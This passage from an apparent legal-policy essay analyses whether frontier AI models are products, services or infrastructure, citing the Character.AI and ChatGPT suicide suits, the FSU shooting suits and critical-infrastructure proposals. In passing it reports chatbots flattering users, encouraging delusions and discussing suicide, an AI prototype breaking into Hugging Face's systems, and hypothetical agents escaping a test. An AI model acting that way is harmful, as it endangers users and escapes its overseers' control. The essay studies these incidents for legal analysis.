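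Florida law gave Judge Conway no definition of a product. Its courts look instead to the purpose of strict liability and to decisions elsewhere, which conflicted over whether social media platforms are products. She therefore separated Garcia's complaints about content from those about design. The content complaints concerned the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from the ideas or expressions within it.

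Sorting allegations this way is difficult. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, but the mannerisms in the complaint included words such as "Uhm" and "Heh", which the chatbot generated by the same process as its remarks about suicide. One could answer that the company chose the chatbot's traits but not its individual sentences. That distinction helps more with a deliberate persona than with an unplanned remark. Judge Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken literally, that reasoning would make almost any harmful output a design problem, since every output depends on the design.

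Her ruling about Google matters more to frontier developers, because their models often reach the public inside someone else's app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI began at Google, that its human-like manner was a defect, and that Google supplied the chips and cloud computing it needed to run. Judge Conway let the claim proceed, but noted that Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public.

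Garcia's negligence claim also survived. Judge Conway held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

A motion to dismiss tests whether the law would allow a remedy if everything in the complaint were true. Judge Conway heard no evidence on whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and a jury could have decided against Garcia on both questions. Her reading of Florida law, as a federal trial judge, also does not bind any other judge. In July 2025 she refused to certify an early appeal, which might have let a higher court settle the point.

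The parties then announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, had already warned that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope.

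### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The largest group of cases is in California. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI from courts around the state be coordinated, and recommended San Francisco as the site. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is numbered JCCP 5431. Coordination lets one judge handle the cases' shared questions while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. OpenAI supported it. Matthew Raine, whose son Adam died at 16, and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed it.

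The original request covered eight of the twelve cases. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to the motion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). More suits followed, including four on 14 October 2026 that the families' lawyers expected to join the group. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

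The plaintiffs learned from *Garcia*, and two of the organisations representing them had also represented Garcia. In their request for coordination, they focus on ChatGPT's features more than on particular sentences it produced. They cite its memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, tendency to flatter and agree, habit of prolonging conversations, and constant availability. They allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn of the danger. Their claims include strict liability for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and breach of consumer protection law.

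OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on that description yet. Judge Murphy's order halted all challenges to the complaints until a judge took charge of the coordinated cases, and in November KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

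If a court accepted OpenAI's description, the strict liability claims would fail, but the negligence and consumer protection claims do not need a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, therefore goes too far in predicting that the description would be "dispositive". State governments have relied heavily on consumer protection claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same October day, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about safety. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, citing the Hugging Face breach. Florida, which had sued in June, pleaded deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance together, so its case does not depend on any one label.

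### A verdict without the label

A social media trial has shown that companies can be found negligent for how they design their services even without a product liability claim. In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The judge had rejected the plaintiffs' four product liability claims before trial.

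SCOCAblog sets out the judge's reasons while disagreeing with them. The judge thought that a social media platform is intangible, and that neither of California's tests for defective design could work when everyone uses a platform differently. The consumer expectations test depends on whether a product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect, and the risk-benefit test compares the design's dangers with its advantages, taking account of safer alternatives. The judge also thought negligence was flexible enough for new technology.

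Other California judges have disagreed. In *Neville v. Snap*, a suit over teenagers who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, the judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the product claims at the outset. A federal judge handling a large group of social media cases examined each feature separately and held that some could be products. The judge overseeing the ChatGPT cases could follow any of these approaches, since none is binding.

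The *K.G.M.* verdict makes the product label look less important than many lawyers had assumed. But negligence cases depend on evidence about conduct, such as what managers knew and how they responded to staff warnings. Thousands of similar claims justified the expense of finding that evidence about Meta and YouTube. A single patient whose allergy Larch left out of a summary may be unable to afford that search, and there may be nothing incriminating to find. The product label would help the patient most if Dunmore's engineers had tested Larch carefully and still missed the fault.

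### The Florida State University suits

OpenAI is contesting both the negligence claims and the product claims in the Florida cases. A gunman attacked Florida State University on 17 April 2025. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court for the estate of Tiru Chabba, who died in the attack. According to Rinkerman's summary, her complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and gave him information about weapons and about when the campus would be busiest. She claims negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous object to someone unfit to have it. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another federal suit in August (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

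In a September motion, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the FSU gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits on the further ground that ChatGPT cannot be a product, much less a defective one. It also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow has argued, in reply to a separate free speech defence, that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct.

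Florida law governs these claims, as it did Garcia's, so her case is the plaintiffs' most useful precedent. The people shot at the university were not using ChatGPT, but this does not necessarily bar a product claim, because the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. The plaintiffs face two greater difficulties. The gunman committed the crime himself, and the complaint concerns facts about guns and campus routines, which are information, and courts have generally refused to treat information as a product.

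Joshi focuses on a missing feature, saying that ChatGPT had no proper way to refer alarming conversations to a human being. If ChatGPT is a product, that omission resembles selling a saw without a guard, and if it is a service, it resembles a counsellor failing to act on a client's threats. OpenAI argues that it did not know what the gunman intended. This is a good defence if ChatGPT is a service but a weaker one if it is a product, because a saw's maker can be at fault without knowing which customer will get hurt.

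### Geistfeld's test

Courts in all these cases ask whether software is enough like a tangible product, but seldom explain why tangibility should matter. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, tries to explain why in an article abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026). Without such an explanation, he argues, courts cannot distinguish a chatbot companion that draws a teenager into a fatal dependency from a program that writes short stories, since both produce only words.

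Geistfeld sees tangibility as a stand-in for two properties. A court can judge the thing's safety from its condition or performance, without asking whether the provider behaved reasonably, and successive people can possess it as it moves through a chain of commercial distribution. A kettle has both. If its handle comes off when the water boils, a court can tell that something is wrong without examining the designer's conduct, and the kettle passed from factory to shop to kitchen. A solicitor's advice has neither. It may turn out badly even though the solicitor did everything right, so a court has to examine how she reached it.

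Because everything a chatbot produces is information, Geistfeld distinguishes two kinds. Representational content reports existing facts, like a figure on a chart, and is either true or false. Judgment-based content depends on the provider's discretion, so a court can assess its quality only by examining how the provider used that discretion. A business that supplies facts implies that they are true, just as a business that sells a kettle implies that the kettle is reasonably safe. On this account, AI output is like a product when it carries an implied promise that a court can check without examining the provider's conduct.

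A companion chatbot marketed to teenagers passes the test because its seller implies that it is reasonably safe for them to talk to, and a court can check this by reading the conversations as a whole. AI-written fiction fails because sellers of fiction don't imply that it is true. Complaints that a story is distressing or badly written are matters of judgment.

Character.AI shows how close these two cases can be. In one sense, Sewell and the chatbot were writing a romance together. Geistfeld's test would make the outcome depend on what the company implicitly promised the teenagers it let use the chatbot, which is a better question than whether "Uhm" is design or expression. But the test also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. A developer might label its companion "interactive fiction" without changing anything else. The test works only if courts infer the promise from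 how a company sells the chatbot and to whom, and disregard the small print.

The test also doesn't specify how safe a product must be to count as reasonably safe. A court could measure the share of safe responses, as OpenAI's physicians did for its hospital tool, without asking how the developer trained the model. But it would still have to decide whether that share was high enough, and comparing it with what a more careful developer could have achieved would bring the provider's conduct back into consideration.

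Suppose Dunmore sells access to Larch to a software company, which builds a record-summarising tool and sells it to the hospital. Larch is now part of a commercial chain. A summary of a patient's allergies is representational, because anyone can check it against the record. On Geistfeld's test the summary is like a product, and an omitted allergy counts against it however diligent Dunmore was. If a doctor asks the same tool which of two reasonable treatments to try first, the answer is closer to judgment and therefore to a service.

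One model can thus fall on both sides of the line within a minute. Geistfeld proposes that some consequences of being in the product business apply to all of a general-purpose model's outputs, however a court classifies each one. The law would hold the distributor to an expert's knowledge and extend liability along the chain of distribution. Who made which promise would still matter, since Dunmore sold a general-purpose model and the software company sold a tool for reading medical records. *Garcia* suggests that Dunmore's exposure would grow with its involvement in building the tool, so supplying only standard access would be safer for it than sending engineers to help.

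Open weights are in some respects the most product-like form of Larch. Customers of the hosted service never possess the model, but a file of weights can pass from Dunmore to a university to a start-up, and each recipient can test its copy without knowing anything about Dunmore's conduct. It is less clear whether the weights are "distributed commercially", because Dunmore charges nothing for the download. Still, a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is acting commercially, unlike a student who posts a small model as a hobby. Product law also usually considers a product's condition when it left its maker. If a stranger retrains Larch to stop refusing dangerous requests, Dunmore can argue that the stranger created the defect, and the victim will reply that Dunmore should have foreseen the retraining.

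A model that Dunmore never distributes is not a product under the Restatement's definition. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence over the unreleased prototype that broke into its systems, but that definition would not help its case.

### The case for calling Larch a service

The argument for calling a hosted model a service is stronger than the usual claim that nobody can touch software. When the hospital uses hosted Larch, it doesn't take possession of anything. Dunmore's computers process each request, and Dunmore can change how they do so overnight. The hospital is paying for continuing work, as it would pay a laboratory to analyse blood samples. Two customers may get entirely different answers, so a jury has no standard specimen to inspect.

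Design law also assumes that somebody designed the feature. A claimant using the risk-benefit test will usually propose a safer alternative, such as a guard on the saw. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that when a generative system summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words or occasionally makes a mistake. National Law Review cites this as a reason the usual design analysis may not fit. If nobody can say which design choice made Larch leave out the allergy, the patient may be unable to say what Dunmore should have done instead. Defenders of the service label can add that negligence still offers a remedy, as the *K.G.M.* plaintiffs found, without making developers strictly liable for words.

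The model's opacity may help the patient more than Dunmore. Traynor wanted strict liability because customers could not find the careless act inside a complicated factory. If even Dunmore's engineers cannot explain the omission, proving that one of them was careless will be harder still. Claimants can also propose alternative designs without understanding the model's inner workings. Age checks, limits on memory and referral to a human are ordinary features that a developer chooses to include or leave out, which is why the complaints against OpenAI focus on them. A claimant who blames the model itself could propose more testing or a different training method, but would find it harder to prove that either would have prevented a particular sentence.

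Larch's answers differ because the questions differ, but the same weights produce all of them for millions of people whom nobody at Dunmore has met. This also weakens the claim that each answer is bespoke. SCOCAblog makes the comparison with a hammer, which is the same product whether the buyer builds a house or hangs a picture. No professional considers the individual case, and that removal of human judgment usually marks something as a product.

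The service label fits better when Dunmore's own staff tailor the model. If its engineers spend two months adapting Larch to one hospital's records and make a mistake, the hospital has a contract with Dunmore, knows who did the work, and can ask what competent engineers would have done. The engineers' position is much like the architect's, and negligence law already provides the right test for their work.

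## Frontier AI as infrastructure

Product law and negligence law compensate people after an injury. They do little for a hospital that Larch has never harmed but that can no longer run its wards properly without it. People who call frontier AI infrastructure usually have this dependence in mind, but the word "infrastructure" covers three legal arrangements.

Governments treat an electricity company as infrastructure in three ways. The country would suffer if the grid failed, so federal agencies treat it as critical infrastructure and help the company guard it against sabotage and hacking. Households usually have no other supplier, so state law treats the company as a public utility, which must connect every home on fair terms at prices that a commission approves. Power lines are expensive and cross other people's land, so governments help to build them with loans, permits and powers to acquire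 land. Each arrangement rests on its own laws, and a business can be under one without the others. A chemical plant, for example, gets federal help against sabotage but chooses its own customers and prices.

### Critical infrastructure in American law

The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the idea of critical infrastructure to the years between the world wars, when American and British theorists speculated that bombing an enemy's industries might win a war cheaply. In the 1990s American officials began to ask which of their own systems an enemy would attack. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress wrote a definition into law that covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

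Model weights can therefore qualify as critical infrastructure, just as a dam can. The requirement that an asset's loss be "debilitating" sets a high bar, but officials have not always kept to it. The government's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks.

Federal policy groups critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency. The Department of Homeland Security leads or helps lead ten of them: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, government facilities, information technology, nuclear power and transport. The other six are the defence industry (Department of Defense), energy (Department of Energy), financial services (Treasury), food and agriculture (Department of Agriculture), health care (Department of Health and Human Services) and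 water (Environmental Protection Agency).

The president decides which sectors are on the list of critical infrastructure. Under the U.S. Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*, the Secretary of Homeland Security must evaluate the list at least every five years and recommend any changes. The president then has 180 days to review the recommendations, revise the list if appropriate and explain the decision to Congress. In its first review under this law, in November 2021, the department considered adding space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology) but didn't formally recommend either. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure kept the same 16 sectors.

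A sector mainly gains a lead agency, which by law must offer specialised expertise to owners and operators and support the sector's programmes. Companies also get threat briefings and free services from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, including intrusion monitoring, scans for weaknesses and tools for assessing their own security.

Designation imposes very few obligations in return. The Congressional Research Service describes the partnerships as voluntary and generally non-regulatory, with owners responsible for the risks to their own assets. Putting Dunmore on the list would not require it to get a licence, serve anyone or hold down its prices, nor would it cap what injured people could claim from the company.

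Binding duties come from other laws. The Transportation Security Administration had power over pipeline security for years but relied on voluntary standards. It issued binding orders only after a 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks comes closest to imposing a duty on companies for belonging to a sector. CISA's proposed rule under that law would require larger companies in every sector to report serious incidents, but in early 2026 the agency was still asking the public how to improve it.

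Dunmore may already be in a sector. The official description of the information technology sector includes software developers and service providers, and companies generally identify their own sector. Advocates of a new AI sector therefore have to show what it would add.

### The case for an AI sector

Two American organisations published proposals in the summer of 2026. One of them, the American Security Project, a national security think tank, recommended in *Securing the Stack* (2026) that AI data centres alone become the 17th critical infrastructure sector, under CISA. The report's most striking evidence was an Iranian drone attack on 1 March that hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The report called this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. It also noted that no federal rule requires background checks for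 everyone who works in such buildings.

*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, went much further. Its definition of the AI sector covers any organisation, facility, technology or industry that exists mainly to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. That includes developers and their model weights, data centres, makers of specialised chips, and platforms that deliver models to customers.

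The organisation applies four tests that CISA proposed for any new sector. A sector's parts must serve a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must stand to gain from coordination with government. The organisation argues that because a handful of companies build the models on which other sectors rely, one compromised model could pass its weakness to everything built on it. AI also depends on electricity and communications, which increasingly depend on AI, so a failure in one could spread to the others. The organisation adds that AI companies face unusual attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data, stealing its weights or copying its abilities by querying it millions of times, and that a company can defend its own premises but cannot protect the whole supply chain from a hostile state.

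The evidence for the disruption test is mixed. The report cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. Frequent use is a poor measure of dependence, since most office workers could write their own memos if the tools were unavailable for two weeks. More worryingly, in July 2025 an intruder put malicious instructions into an official version of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. But the intruder tampered with the software around the model, and existing sectors already deal with this familiar kind of attack on software suppliers.

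The test about existing rules is even harder to pass because of the precedent set for space. Officials explained in 2024 that space was already so much a part of many sectors that a separate space sector did not make sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space had regulators with authority over its main functions, whereas no agency has comparable authority over AI. That distinction is fair, but AI is at least as much a part of many sectors as space is. If nearly every sector uses AI, its risks may be easier to manage within each sector.

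The report recommends a lead agency devoted to AI but does not name one. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, which accompanied the report's release, co-author Jessica Maksimov preferred CISA because it is already the lead agency for several sectors and can coordinate across the whole government.

Two former officials interviewed for the same article agreed that frontier developers would probably receive the designation in some form, but doubted that the process would be simple. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicted a turf war. He had seen the campaign for a space sector fail over who would own it, and the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that an executive order makes CISA, the Treasury and the National Security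 Agency jointly responsible for setting up classified AI testing. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's risk management centre, said the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function, so telling a new one to copy them would not settle much. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 study that found fewer than half of the sectors had an active community of companies.

Hayden also described a way to avoid the argument over a new sector. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework for confidential talks between government and industry, to replace one it had abolished in March 2025. The new framework lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so Anthropic or OpenAI could join the information technology sector without a presidential decision.

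In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the first addition to its list since 2015. Ministers promised a team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies and coordinated help in an emergency. A separate bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed requiring large data centres to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. The designation covers the computers on which a model runs but leaves open whether the model itself is infrastructure.

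### The administration's position in autumn 2026

The Trump administration did not take up the idea of an AI sector. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (June 2026) calls for fewer advisory bodies across the infrastructure sectors and says the federal government should not be the nation's "default insurer". Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, was also moving away from broad sectors. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he wanted to concentrate on the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do most damage. Under that approach, identifying a data centre that serves a hundred hospitals would matter more than creating an AI sector.

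Officials mostly discussed AI as a tool for defending other infrastructure. In July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses frontier models to send threat and repair information to defenders in government and business, according to S&P Global. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted to weave AI into critical infrastructure to protect it, according to Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*. Cairncross also urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents working there. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, went further and asked for safeguards to protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI. Frank Cilluffo had argued in 2023 for adding space systems to the list of critical infrastructure sectors, but his concern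 here was not with that list.

*Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA, the agency advocates want in charge, had lost about a third of its staff and cut back its help to infrastructure operators. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was absent from public discussion of the task force, and that experts said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result. Adding a new sector would have given CISA more work when it was already less able to help the existing 16 sectors.

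Kolasky returned to the subject on 3 December in *Load-Bearing*, written with two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky 2026). They are more concerned with the sectors that use AI than with AI as a sector. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to many cyber threats that they still struggle with. An AI error at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a water company could cut off the supply. They also expect AI to displace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. They want remedies in place soon, before AI is so deeply built into operators' systems that changes become too expensive.

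Their comparison suggests a better way to judge whether Larch is critical than by the sector using it. Larch is critical where it runs something the public cannot go without and nobody can quickly do by hand. A water company that lets Larch adjust its pumps meets that test, unlike a bank that uses it to draft letters.

### Frontier AI as a public utility

A critical infrastructure designation protects a company's operations, while public utility law restricts how the company treats its customers. A utility must normally serve everyone in its territory who can pay, offer similar customers equal terms, and charge prices that a regulator has approved to cover its costs plus a reasonable return. Many utilities also need permission to stop providing a service.

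The American version of the idea goes back at least to *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). A few firms controlled the grain warehouses in Chicago, and Midwestern farmers had no other practical route to market. Illinois capped what the firms could charge, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap because the warehouses were "affected with a public interest".

Scholars who apply this tradition to AI rely on three premises: high fixed costs, few suppliers and wide dependence.

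In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek focus on fixed costs. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while serving each additional customer is comparatively cheap. Suppose training costs $2 billion and serving each customer costs $30 a year. A developer with 100 million customers spends $50 on each, including $20 for training. A rival with 20 million customers spends $130 on each, including $100 for training. If both charge $100, the larger developer makes a profit and the smaller one loses money. Such a market tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several.

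Vipra and Korinek expected this tendency only among the most capable models, with strong competition just behind them. Their remedies are milder than classic utility regulation. They want competition authorities to stop a dominant developer from extending its power into the businesses that use its models, and regulators to set standards for matters such as safety, reliability and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together).

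In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman describe AI as a stack of industries, running from chips through cloud computing and models to applications, with several highly concentrated layers. A company that is strong in one layer can favour its own business in the next. Narechania and Sitaraman draw on the law of networks, platforms and utilities for remedies, including equal treatment of customers, separate ownership of different layers, and publicly owned computing as an alternative to private suppliers.

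Carnegie's evidence supports the dependence premise better than the others, but dependence on AI in general does not make anyone dependent on Dunmore. That depends on how easily customers can leave, and falling prices count against the utility argument. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and monopolists rarely cut prices that steeply. Defenders of the argument can answer that developers may be spending investors' money to win customers whom they will charge more later, as some ride-hailing companies did. They can also answer that the price of an old capability is different from the price of the newest one.

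Both replies are weaker when anyone can download a good substitute. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and any cloud company can run them without paying for their training. If Dunmore doubled its price for summarising patient records, the hospital could switch to an open-weight model that does the job nearly as well. A customer that needs the strongest model available, such as a security firm defending against attackers who have it, cannot switch, so Vipra and Korinek's argument still holds there. Open weights also don't reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing, because downloaded models still have to run on someone's hardware. The supply of free models will last only as long as companies are willing to pay for training and give the results away.

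Price control is therefore the least suitable part of the utility package. A regulator usually takes months to examine a company's costs and set a price, and by then the same service would be selling for far less.

Equal terms are easier to defend, because the case for them does not depend on Dunmore being a monopolist. Suppose Dunmore sells its own tool for summarising medical records and also supplies Larch to a smaller company with a competing tool. Dunmore could give that company a slower version of Larch, or withhold the next model until its own tool had used it for six months. The smaller company may have built its software around Larch and need a year to switch. A rule requiring equal terms would protect it during that year, and would be a small burden on Dunmore if Dunmore did not plan to favour its own tool.

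The duty to serve is harder to apply to frontier AI. Developers limit some abilities to approved customers and close accounts that look dangerous, and a strict duty to serve everyone would make both harder. Utility law does make exceptions for misuse, however. Federal law requires a telephone company to cut off a line when police notify it in writing that the line is being used for illegal gambling. A similar rule for AI could let developers refuse dangerous requests while forbidding them to drop a lawful customer without notice or reason.

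### Public support for data centres and power

Politicians who promise AI infrastructure usually mean buildings and electricity. The White House's resilience strategy mentions accelerating the AI build-out and a Ratepayer Protection Pledge meant to strengthen the grid and make electricity more affordable for families and businesses. The American Security Project estimated that 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, mainly by a lack of power, and called for faster permits for new power plants.

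Under this kind of support, Dunmore is a customer of infrastructure, and its only duties are the conditions that officials attach. If a county approves Dunmore's new data centre in nine months instead of three years, Dunmore must meet the permit's conditions, perhaps a limit on water use or a payment towards a substation, but it has no duty to provide the local hospital with continuous service.

Advocates often combine this meaning with the others. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the lead agency for its proposed sector to coordinate financing and faster permitting as well as security. This may make political sense, since companies are more likely to welcome a designation that brings power lines. But it also makes it easy for a developer to accept public money by arguing that AI is infrastructure, then reject a duty to serve by arguing that it is an ordinary business. A legislature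 that pays for a data centre is in a good position to ask for something in return.

### A two-day outage

Suppose hosted Larch fails at six on a Tuesday morning and returns at six on Thursday. At the hospital, doctors go back to reading full records, discharges slow, and by Wednesday the emergency department is sending some ambulances elsewhere. The bank returns to an older fraud filter and blocks many legitimate payments. The water company switches its pumps to manual control and finds that only two of its engineers still know how to run them.

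If a hostile state caused the failure, a critical infrastructure designation would be useful, because CISA could help Dunmore find the intruder and warn other developers about the method the same day. If one of Dunmore's own engineers caused it with a faulty update, the government would have little to add. In either case, CISA could not use the designation to order Dunmore to restore the hospital's service first.

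More data centres would help if the failure began with a fire or power cut at one site, but not if it began with a faulty update that reached every site within minutes.

The customers could turn to Dunmore's rivals, but perhaps not all at once. If Dunmore handles 40% of the demand for hosted frontier models, its rivals handle the other 60%, and each rival can take on a tenth more work than usual, together they can absorb another 6% of total demand, or 15% of what Dunmore has dropped. A hospital that signed a contract with a second supplier may find that thousands of other customers did the same. The overlapping failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026 suggest that even this spare capacity may not be available when it is needed.

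Somebody has to decide who gets the 15%. Without a rule, the rivals will probably favour their existing customers and whoever pays most, and a trading firm can outbid a hospital. Electricity companies plan for this, and commonly restore hospitals and water plants before ordinary homes. A utility regulator could require AI companies to follow the same order of priority and keep a minimum of spare capacity. Spare capacity costs money even when unused, which is one reason utility regulators control prices and reliability together. They let the company recover the cost from its customers and check that it built the reserve.

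A cheaper remedy would not require classifying Dunmore. The agencies that supervise hospitals, banks and water companies could require each of them to be able to work for a week without its main AI supplier. The bank would keep its old fraud filter in working order, the hospital might run a weaker open-weight model on its own machines, and the water company would train more than two engineers. The Financial Stability Board's chair asked something close to this of banks and their suppliers three days before the September failures. The requirement puts the duty on the organisations that know which of their tasks cannot wait. It works less well for customers too small to have a fallback, and they have the strongest claim to a duty of continuous service from Dunmore.

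### A model that helps an attacker

Now suppose that Larch works perfectly for the whole two days. A man who knows little about hacking pays for an account, poses as a security tester, and uses Larch to find a flaw in the control software of a town's water company. He changes the chemical dosing, and several hundred people fall ill.

Spare capacity and faster permits are irrelevant to this case, and a duty to serve could make it worse by requiring Dunmore to accept the attacker as a customer. Critical infrastructure law applies mainly to the water company, which is already in a designated sector. CISA could help the water company expel the intruder and could warn other towns. Dunmore has lost nothing, and Larch has suffered neither incapacity nor destruction, the two events in the statutory definition. The proposed reporting rule covers attacks on a company's own systems, so Dunmore would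 probably have nothing to report.

The one remaining benefit of designating Dunmore would be that the government could warn the company about the attacker's methods and Dunmore could describe what it had seen in his account. But companies may hesitate to share that much. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that ANCHOR-CI omits the liability protection that participants had under the earlier framework. A lawyer might well advise Dunmore not to discuss its part in a poisoning with competitors and officials.

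Critical infrastructure law is of limited use here because it is meant to protect valuable assets from attackers, and protecting the public from the assets themselves takes different rules. The law was written with terrorists and bombers in mind, and the federal sentencing guidelines accordingly allow heavier punishment for hackers who disrupt critical infrastructure. Most of the threats cited in the case for making AI a critical infrastructure sector are also possible attacks on AI companies, such as stealing weights, poisoning data or cutting cables.

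Nuclear power has both kinds. It is a designated sector, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its own powers to set and enforce the requirements that keep reactors from harming people nearby. Many of those requirements date from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which was not an attack. The chemical sector is an example of how little designation does without such powers. Congress let CISA's mandatory anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants expire in July 2023. The plants are still designated as critical infrastructure, but following CISA's advice is now voluntary.

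The two aims do overlap when an enemy could turn the asset itself against the public. A thief who copied Larch's weights could train away its refusals and use it against any number of water companies, so strong security at Dunmore's data centres would protect the town as well as the company. Both 2026 proposals include federal security standards for data centres, and this is a good argument for those standards. But they would not have stopped the man who poisoned the water, who stole nothing from Dunmore and used an ordinary paid account.

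## Who pays for harm under each classification

The townspeople who fell ill when a stranger used Larch to tamper with their water will want compensation. The stranger probably has little money, and the water company may have been as careful as any other, so they may have to seek it from Dunmore. How the law classifies Larch partly determines whether Dunmore has to pay and how much it has reason to spend on preventing such an attack.

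### Harm done by research

American law has no special liability rule for researchers, so a laboratory that injures a stranger is ordinarily liable only for negligence. Suppose agents escape from one of Dunmore's tests and scramble a freight company's records. The freight company must show that a reasonable developer would have contained the test better, and that better containment would have kept the agents out. Dunmore holds nearly all the evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can make Dunmore hand over documents before trial, but the search is slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, overstates this difficulty when it calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" for victims of frontier developers.

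Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the freight company would not have to prove negligence. Training frontier models is uncommon enough to qualify, but the danger is harder to establish, because the activity must carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Developers admit that they cannot fully predict a new model's abilities, which suggests that care does not remove the risk, but almost all training runs so far have injured nobody. Even if a judge decided that Dunmore's testing was abnormally dangerous, the freight company would still have to prove negligence, because physical harm means injury to people or tangible property, which does not include scrambled records.

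A legislature that valued research highly could also make researchers less liable than negligence law does. Congress did this for drugmakers in the PREP Act of 2005, which protects the makers of designated emergency vaccines and drugs from almost all injury suits except those over wilful misconduct. Seriously injured people can apply to a federal fund. If Congress passed a similar law for AI laboratories without a fund, the freight company would get no compensation.

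### Hacks by AI agents

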